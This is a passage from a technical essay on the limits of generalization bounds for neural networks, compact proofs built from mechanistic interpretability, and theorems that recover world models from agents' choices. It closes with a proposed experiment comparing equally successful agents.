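A stronger objection is that a whole family of proofs may be unable to explain generalization. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) first examined existing bounds by training five-layer networks on MNIST with different amounts of data. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but two well-known bounds based on the weights rose by a factor of almost 5. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a satisfactory explanation should not depend on batch size.

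Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind most generalization bounds. It bounds the difference between training error and true error for every classifier in a set at once, and the bound holds for all but a small share of possible training sets. To get the tightest bound the method allows, they restricted the set to the classifiers that the training algorithm would produce from those training sets. Then they constructed a simple problem in which even this bound is useless.

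Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each labeled +1 or −1. Every example has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.063 times its label, and a million noise coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 0.000032. The algorithm multiplies each example by its label, adds up the products, and uses the sum as the weights of a linear classifier.

On a new example, the signal coordinate contributes 4 times the label to the classifier's output. The example's noise coordinates are unrelated to the noise in the weights, so they add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong only if this amount exceeds 4 in the direction opposite the label, which happens for about one in 25,000 examples.

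The noise matters much more on a training example because the weights contain that example's own noise. The noise coordinates contribute about 32 times the label to the output, bringing it to about 36 times the label, so the classifier gets every training example right.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the signal and labels the same, changes the noise's contribution to −32 times the label. The output is then about −28 times the label, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. Yet the reversed dataset was exactly as likely to occur as the original.

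A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of training sets, at most a quarter in the theorem. The reversals of the datasets it covers are together as likely as those datasets, so it cannot exclude all of them and must cover some dataset along with its reversal. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the reversal, so the bound on the difference must be nearly 100 percentage points. Analyzing the algorithm more closely cannot tighten the bound, because it already covers only classifiers that the algorithm produces, nearly all of which have very low true error.

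Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect when they trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on new points was small and fell as the training set grew.

The argument assumes that the bound limits the difference between true error and training error in both directions. Researchers usually state PAC-Bayes bounds only as limits on how far the true error exceeds the training error, but Nagarajan and Kolter showed that these bounds are nearly vacuous here too. The argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to build one from existing tools. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained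 with explicit penalties on the weights.

The example has a thousand noise coordinates for every training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that networks trained on real images behave the same way, but nobody has shown this. They think training finds a simple rule that decides nearly every new case, along with small irregularities specific to the training set, which are harmless but make the bound useless.

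### When the bound concerns another network

This conjecture would explain why informative bounds usually apply to a modified network. Compressing a network or adding noise to its weights may remove the irregularities and leave the simple rule. In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves only the signal coordinate, and so only two possible rules, one for each sign of its weight. Zero training errors on 1,000 examples then guarantee a true error of at most 0.4% with 95% confidence. But this guarantee applies only to the modified classifier, and Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that no uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original.

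Bazinet and colleagues avoid this obstacle by measuring how often the two classifiers disagree. If the original and the simplified classifier agree on 1,000 new, unlabelled examples, as they almost certainly would, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 0.3% of all examples. With 90% confidence, the original's true error is then at most 0.7%. The method works because it uses new examples, on which the original has no special weakness.

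A bound on a different network can therefore still give a guarantee for the original, but it may not explain why the original generalizes. In the linear example, the two classifiers agree because the noise in the weights has nothing to do with the noise in new examples. We know this only because we know how Nagarajan and Kolter generated the data, since measuring the agreement doesn't reveal its cause. With real networks, the two also differ in accuracy. The compressed CIFAR-10 network used by Bazinet and colleagues made more than twice as many errors as the original, so whatever makes the original better is missing from the network that the compression bound describes.

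### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues proved that, when a network has far more capacity than data, a bound cannot be tight for every algorithm and every data distribution if it depends only on the class of networks, the training set and the trained network.

Two situations with very different true errors can look the same to someone who sees only the training data and the returned classifier. Suppose a learner is trained on exactly half of a collection of pictures with completely arbitrary labels. In one situation, it happens to return the correct labelling of the whole collection, so its true error is zero. In the other, it fits the training half but labels the rest arbitrarily. It then gets half of the unseen pictures wrong, so its true error is a quarter. Any estimate based only on the training half and the classifier must be the same in both situations, so it is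 off by at least an eighth in one of them.

Taking the training algorithm into account can help, but only up to a point. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns some problems well, there must be others for which no bound on its error is tight. One of their examples is a class of algorithms that learn parity functions, which report whether a particular subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. These algorithms prefer some parity functions to others. If the true function is a preferred one, they make no errors. Otherwise they may return a wrong function that still fits all the training data. Any wrong parity function errs on half of all inputs, so a single estimate of the error must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

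Neither theorem implies that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound on MNIST, for example, was informative. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a bound should state the data or algorithms for which they expect it to be tight. They also acknowledge that other researchers may not consider tightness everywhere important.

In a PAC-Bayes bound, the prior contains this assumption about the data. According to *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025), the best guarantee that such a bound can give depends only on how much probability the prior puts on predictors of each quality. For example, with 50,000 examples and no training errors, an error bound of 10% requires a KL(Q‖P) of at most about 5,250. If Q contains only accurate networks, the prior must give accurate networks a total probability of at least e^−5,250, or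 about 10^−2,280. Though tiny, this is far more than a uniform prior over 32-bit weights gives any single network. The bound follows from this probability but does not explain why the prior makes accurate networks so likely. If the researcher learned the prior from data, part of the explanation lies in the training that produced it, which the bound does not cover.

Zhang and Louis directly estimate a probability of this kind, the chance that a network with random weights fits the training labels. The resulting bound is tight, ranks MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty, and falls with more data at about the right rate. The estimate assumes an infinitely wide network and ignores training, so it can't account for differences between optimizers or for the features networks learn. The result suggests that much of the explanation for generalization on these simple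 datasets lies in which functions the architecture makes likely before training.

### Proofs that need an understanding of the model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for guarantees that, unlike a held-out test, require knowledge of how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out.

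Researchers trained 151 small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers found from the weights that a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that receives the most attention.

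There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and Gross and colleagues fixed their distribution in advance. A proof can therefore guarantee a lower bound on accuracy without a training sample or a confidence level. They wrote 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. They also counted each proof's "unexplained dimensions", the free parameters that it has to treat as unknown. A proof with fewer unexplained dimensions uses more understanding of the model.

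| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 (about 141 trillion) | 2^30 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 2^14 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 2^13 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for adding components | 2^21 | 2^13 | 34.9% |
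| Also replace parts of the model with simpler approximations | 2^21 | 2^13 | 28.3% |

Running the model on every input, the counterpart of a held-out test, gives the exact accuracy of any model without requiring an understanding of how it works. Checking only inputs with at most three different numbers takes about four million times fewer operations and loses less than five points. This works because the model's structure guarantees that if it is right on all the simpler inputs built from an input's largest number, its last number and one of the others, it is also right on the input itself.

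The shorter proofs use more understanding of the model, including how it handles large and small numbers, but their guarantees are much weaker. A guarantee of 28.3% accuracy is barely informative, because a model that repeated the last of the four numbers would be right 25.8% of the time.

The guarantees were also tighter when the explanation of the model was more accurate. Several strategies approximate a model's attention by a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention, and these strategies gave tighter guarantees for those of the 151 models that fit the pattern more closely. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the quality of the approximation accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works, with tightness as a measure of accuracy and shortness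 as a measure of simplicity. It cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

These proofs come closer to identifying causes than the statistical bounds do, because each step relies on a claim about a particular part of the model, and researchers can test that claim by changing the part. When Gross and colleagues removed the component that makes attention depend on a number's position, accuracy stayed the same, as their interpretation predicted.

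So far the method works only on a toy task with a one-layer model, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The main obstacle to larger models is that small errors accumulate. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each close to a simple approximation. The actual error in the product is small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the individual errors could combine. This worst case is orders of magnitude larger and makes the guarantee trivial. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical combination of errors instead, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

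## What a tight world-model bound would show about an agent

Gross and colleagues could check their interpretation by removing a component of the model, because each step of a compact proof concerns a particular component. A world-model bound concerns only the agent's choices. Suppose such a bound were tight enough for those choices to determine every transition probability to within 0.01. For a flawless agent, this takes 2,500 attempts per goal with the formula in Theorem 1 and 100 with the exact inequalities.

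### What the choices contain

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its first moves can build a table of its environment and use it to simulate that environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate table is enough, in principle, to plan for any well-defined objective without further experience.

Even an error of 0.01 matters on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 0.99 chance of working, and one failure ruins it. The true chance of success is 61%, but the table could list each step at anything from 0.98 to 1, so the estimate could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. With 100 attempts, the table would also give a probability of zero to an accident that happens once in 200 tries.

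The bound does not show that the agent keeps such a table or consults it. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Other researchers look for the model inside the network. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature, such as the position in a board game, from the network's activations. They then alter the activations and check whether the agent's moves change as if the board had changed. Altering the activations tests whether the agent uses the feature, which researchers can't learn from its choices alone.

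Richens and colleagues note that a probe usually has to learn from labelled examples, so it may be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent or in the probe. Probes also tend to recover the current state rather than the effects of actions. The either-or procedure needs no access to the weights and is the same for every agent, but it can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly.

### An agent that moves at random

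Cifuentes's third theorem shows that an agent may do very little with the information in its choices. The theorem extends the result for randomizing agents to environments that the agent only partly observes. The proof uses the fact, mentioned earlier, that an agent that acts at random after its first move does as well on the either-or goals as any other agent. Since none of its later actions depend on what it sees, how well it sees doesn't affect the calculation.

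Suppose that in the row of five positions every action works with the same probability and all five positions look alike to the agent. An agent that moves at random is in the middle a third of the time and goes right half of those times, so it makes an attempt about every six steps and needs about 300 steps for 50 attempts. An agent that always goes right needs about 150 steps, and one that can see its position and heads straight back to the middle needs about 100. All three have the same chance of success if they start with the same move, because the goals have no deadline.

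The result therefore depends on the agent's initial comparison of two probabilities. An agent that stored one switch point for each transition and otherwise moved at random would perform perfectly on every goal in the proof but poorly on a task like fetching an object.

In the row where all positions look alike, such an agent could not have learned its switch points by observing the effects of its actions. Either its designer supplied them or it learned them from feedback on whether earlier bets succeeded.

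Theorem 1 does assume competence on many goals that random movement cannot handle, such as "reach state A, then move straight to state B". No physical table could list a move for every goal up to depth 101, so an agent that met the full premise would have to compute its moves from something much shorter. This is a reason to expect it to store information about the environment that it uses across goals. That information could still be unrecognizable as a table, with each probability spread over thousands of weights. A tester who offers only the goals in the proof cannot tell this agent from the one that moves at random.

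Cifuentes attributes the oddity to the goals referring to true states, which the agent may never see. An agent can achieve such a goal without realizing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, and all positions looked alike, success would depend only on the agent's own actions. The best policy would then be the same for every p, so a tester could learn nothing about p from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities a tester could recover when some states produce different observations.

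In the row, a penalty for slowness could also spoil the result. A successful attempt moves the agent away from the middle and a failed one leaves it there, so a run with few successes finishes sooner. The penalty would bias the agent towards "at most k successes" even when that was the less likely outcome, and its switch point would depend on travel time as well as p.

### When the agent has to remember

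Nayebi also studies agents that see only part of the state, but has them bet on future observations. Each bet comes with a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in the set, and the actions are then carried out. The best bet depends on what has happened so far, so the agent may need memory.

Suppose an agent sees a green or a red light and then enters a corridor that always looks the same. After green, the door at the end opens with probability 0.9, and after red with probability 0.1. An agent that no longer remembers the colour has to bet the same way in both cases. If it bets that the door will open, it does as well as possible after green, but after red it succeeds 10% of the time when it could have succeeded 90% of the time. Relative to the best possible success rate, its failure rate after red is 0.89. Its average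 failure rate over the two colours is 0.44, the same as if it had tossed a coin.

Theorem 5 of Nayebi generalizes this example. If a tenth of the evaluation consists of such cases, an agent that forgets the difference in all of them has an average failure rate of at least 0.044. A lower measured average proves that the agent's memory separates at least some of these histories. "Memory" here means whatever summary of the past the agent's choices depend on, so this result, too, shows that the agent retains information but not where in a network it is stored.

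We learn much less from these bets about the size of a probability. If a door opens with probability 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another, the best bet is the same in both. Nayebi proves that two environments can have the same best choice for every possible bet while their probabilities differ. The goals in Theorem 1 avoid this problem by having the agent repeat an attempt N times and by varying k, but an agent cannot return to the same history N times.

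Nayebi's remedy is to offer a lottery as the alternative. The agent can bet on the door or on a lottery that pays off with probability λ, and the tester varies λ over K evenly spaced values. The λ at which the agent changes its mind is its estimate of the probability. If its average failure rate is δ̄, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

An average failure rate of 0.01 therefore allows a typical error of 0.14, however many lotteries the tester uses. For a typical error of 0.01 with K = 100, the average failure rate must be below 0.00004. A better proof could not relax this requirement much. An agent that underestimates a near-certain event by 0.01 errs only on the few lotteries that fall between its estimate and the true probability, and loses very little on each, so its average failure rate is only about 0.00005.

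Cifuentes and Nayebi reach different conclusions because they test different goals. As Nayebi puts it, "Necessity is task-relative". In the row where all positions look alike, an agent that is flawless on Cifuentes's goals must know how often every move works but needs no memory. An agent that is flawless on Nayebi's goals needs neither, because the observations never change and every bet on them is trivial. With the coloured lights, Nayebi's bets require a memory that Cifuentes's goals do not. At the extreme, one-step goals reveal no transition probabilities.

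### Beliefs and facts

In a variant of their theorem, Richens and colleagues measure the agent against its own model and recover that model, whether or not it is accurate.

The earlier agent, with one wrong entry in its table (0.6 instead of 0.5), is flawless by its own model. With N = 100, the tester can therefore report its belief as 0.60 to within 0.01. But the agent fails so badly on some goals in the actual environment that Theorem 1 only guarantees that 0.60 is within 0.29 of the truth. A tester who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell which case applies, as Lu and colleagues' theorem on agents that fail also implies.

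This variant assumes that a world model exists rather than proving it. Older theorems that derive beliefs from choices do the same. Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility under some set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues object that one might fit such probabilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their variant assumes less than Savage's theorem because it needs only the agent's choices, not a ranking of all its options, and it tolerates imperfect planning.

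The version of the theorem about the accuracy of an agent's model is more useful for judging what the agent is capable of, while the version about its beliefs, including the false ones, is more useful for predicting what it will do.

### Predicting the agent in a changed environment

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how far such beliefs predict new behaviour. The paper assumes more than a bound of 0.01 would give, namely that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff under an internal causal model, and that this model predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment exactly.

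Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the training data, 60% of patients do well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. The data also record blood pressure as 0 or 1, with 40% of patients at 1. Suppose the patients also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the training data equally well.

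| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

An agent with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, and an agent with model B would switch to treatment 0. Nothing in their past behaviour distinguishes them. The models differ on how the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was 0 would respond if a drug changed it, and the training data contain no such case.

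Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for ruling out a decision. In this example, an observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1 would still be better when every patient whose blood pressure had to change did badly on treatment 1 and well on treatment 0. Among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, everyone does well on treatment 1 and half do well on treatment 0, so the condition holds only if more than two thirds of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1.

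Smaller gaps in the observer's knowledge make the agent's decisions even harder to predict. If the agent's training predictions are exact, it could believe that treatment 1 gives a chance of doing well up to 0.4 lower than treatment 0 does. This limit rises to about 0.55 if its predictions can be off by a total of 0.1. It rises to 0.64 if the agent pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when that measure is good. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

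If giving the second drug had been one of the agent's actions, an accurate transition table would have had to include its effects. The table covers new goals in the same environment but not outside changes to the environment. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that when two variables change in the same step, the table does not show which influences the other. An agent may need to know this to adapt when something outside its control fixes one of them.

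### Models recovered from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested agents that planned on explicit tables, so recovering a model from agents that learn without one would be stronger evidence. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They study agents that learn Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a state while pursuing a goal. They recover the model from these values rather than from choices between outcomes, so the method needs access to the agent's internal values.

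A Q-value is an average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an action has two possible results, which the agent values at 10 and 2 for some goal, and its Q-value for the action is 6.8. Then 10p + 2(1 − p) = 6.8, so the agent treats the first result as having probability 0.6. Each further goal adds another equation. For a random environment with a finite number of states, Letcher and colleagues prove that the Q-values generally determine the whole table of transition probabilities once there are as many goals as states. In a deterministic environment, one goal is usually enough. The accuracy of the estimated probabilities depends on the goals. If the agent valued the two results at 10 and 9.9, an error of 0.01 in the Q-value would shift the estimate of p by 0.1.

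In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, one goal was sufficient to recover the world model almost perfectly when the environment had no randomness, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm with a continuous range of positions, four goals gave an accurate model.

The Reacher experiment also bears on the difference between containing a model and using it. The original agent had trained only on position goals. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies on velocity goals, entirely inside the model recovered from that agent's values, and these policies were close to optimal in the real environment. The values therefore contained enough information for the velocity goals, but a separate learner had to extract and use it.

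*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory towards language models. It proves that agents able to carry out a range of instructions must have partial world models, which cover only the states and actions relevant to what a user might want. In tabletop robotics tasks, partial models narrowed the search for a plan and earned higher rewards than full world models. This is evidence that partial models are useful for planning, but it doesn't show whether a language model's choices reveal an accurate partial model. I have not found an experiment that runs the either-or test on a language model or compares its result with probes of the activations.

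### Agents with equal success

The world-model theorems have a mixed record on the four tests for generalization bounds. They are valid, since the proofs hold for every agent that meets the premise. They can beat a trivial guess in principle, but Theorem 1 gave no bound for any agent in the experiment by Richens and colleagues.

It is unknown whether these bounds rank agents correctly. The bound in Theorem 1 depends on the agent only through the number of attempts N and the failure rate δ, so two agents with the same N and δ get the same bound even if one has a much better model. Letcher and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its recovered model. But these agents performed at different levels, and a factor such as longer training could improve performance and the model separately. Lu and colleagues' maze comparison used a single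 agent on two tasks, so it did not compare agents.

A more informative experiment would compare agents that are equally successful. Researchers could train several hundred networks on goals such as reaching a particular state, in an environment with known transition probabilities, varying the network size, random seed and training goals. They would keep 40 networks whose success rates on a common set of goals lie within one percentage point of each other, then use either-or goals to recover a table of transition probabilities from each and measure its error. Finally, they would test all 40 on goals unlike those in training, such as reaching one state while avoiding another.

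If the recovered model matters, agents whose recovered models have lower error should do better on the new goals. With 40 agents and no real relation, Kendall's rank correlation would exceed about 0.22 in either direction less than one time in 20. Measuring each success rate over 10,000 attempts would keep its standard error to at most half a percentage point. The researchers should also check whether the recovered error predicts success better than a simpler measure, such as training time.

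All the agents would need training on either-or goals. Otherwise, a large error in the recovered world model might only mean that the agent had never been given such a goal. The agents could train on goals about half of the transitions, and the researchers could recover the other half.

The researchers would have to change the recovered model to find out whether it helps cause the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a short cut that works with probability 0.5 on each try, which takes two steps on average, or by a detour that always takes three. The researchers lower the probability to 0.2, which raises the short cut's average to five steps. They then retrain the agent only on bets about that transition, without letting it travel the route.

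If the agent's bets and its movements draw on the same model, it should now take the detour. If it stores its answers to bets separately, as the agent that moves at random does, its bets will change but its route will not. Retraining a copy of the agent on bets about an unrelated transition would show whether retraining by itself disturbs the route. Conversely, the researchers could let the agent practise the altered route and then check whether its bets have moved from 0.5 towards 0.2.
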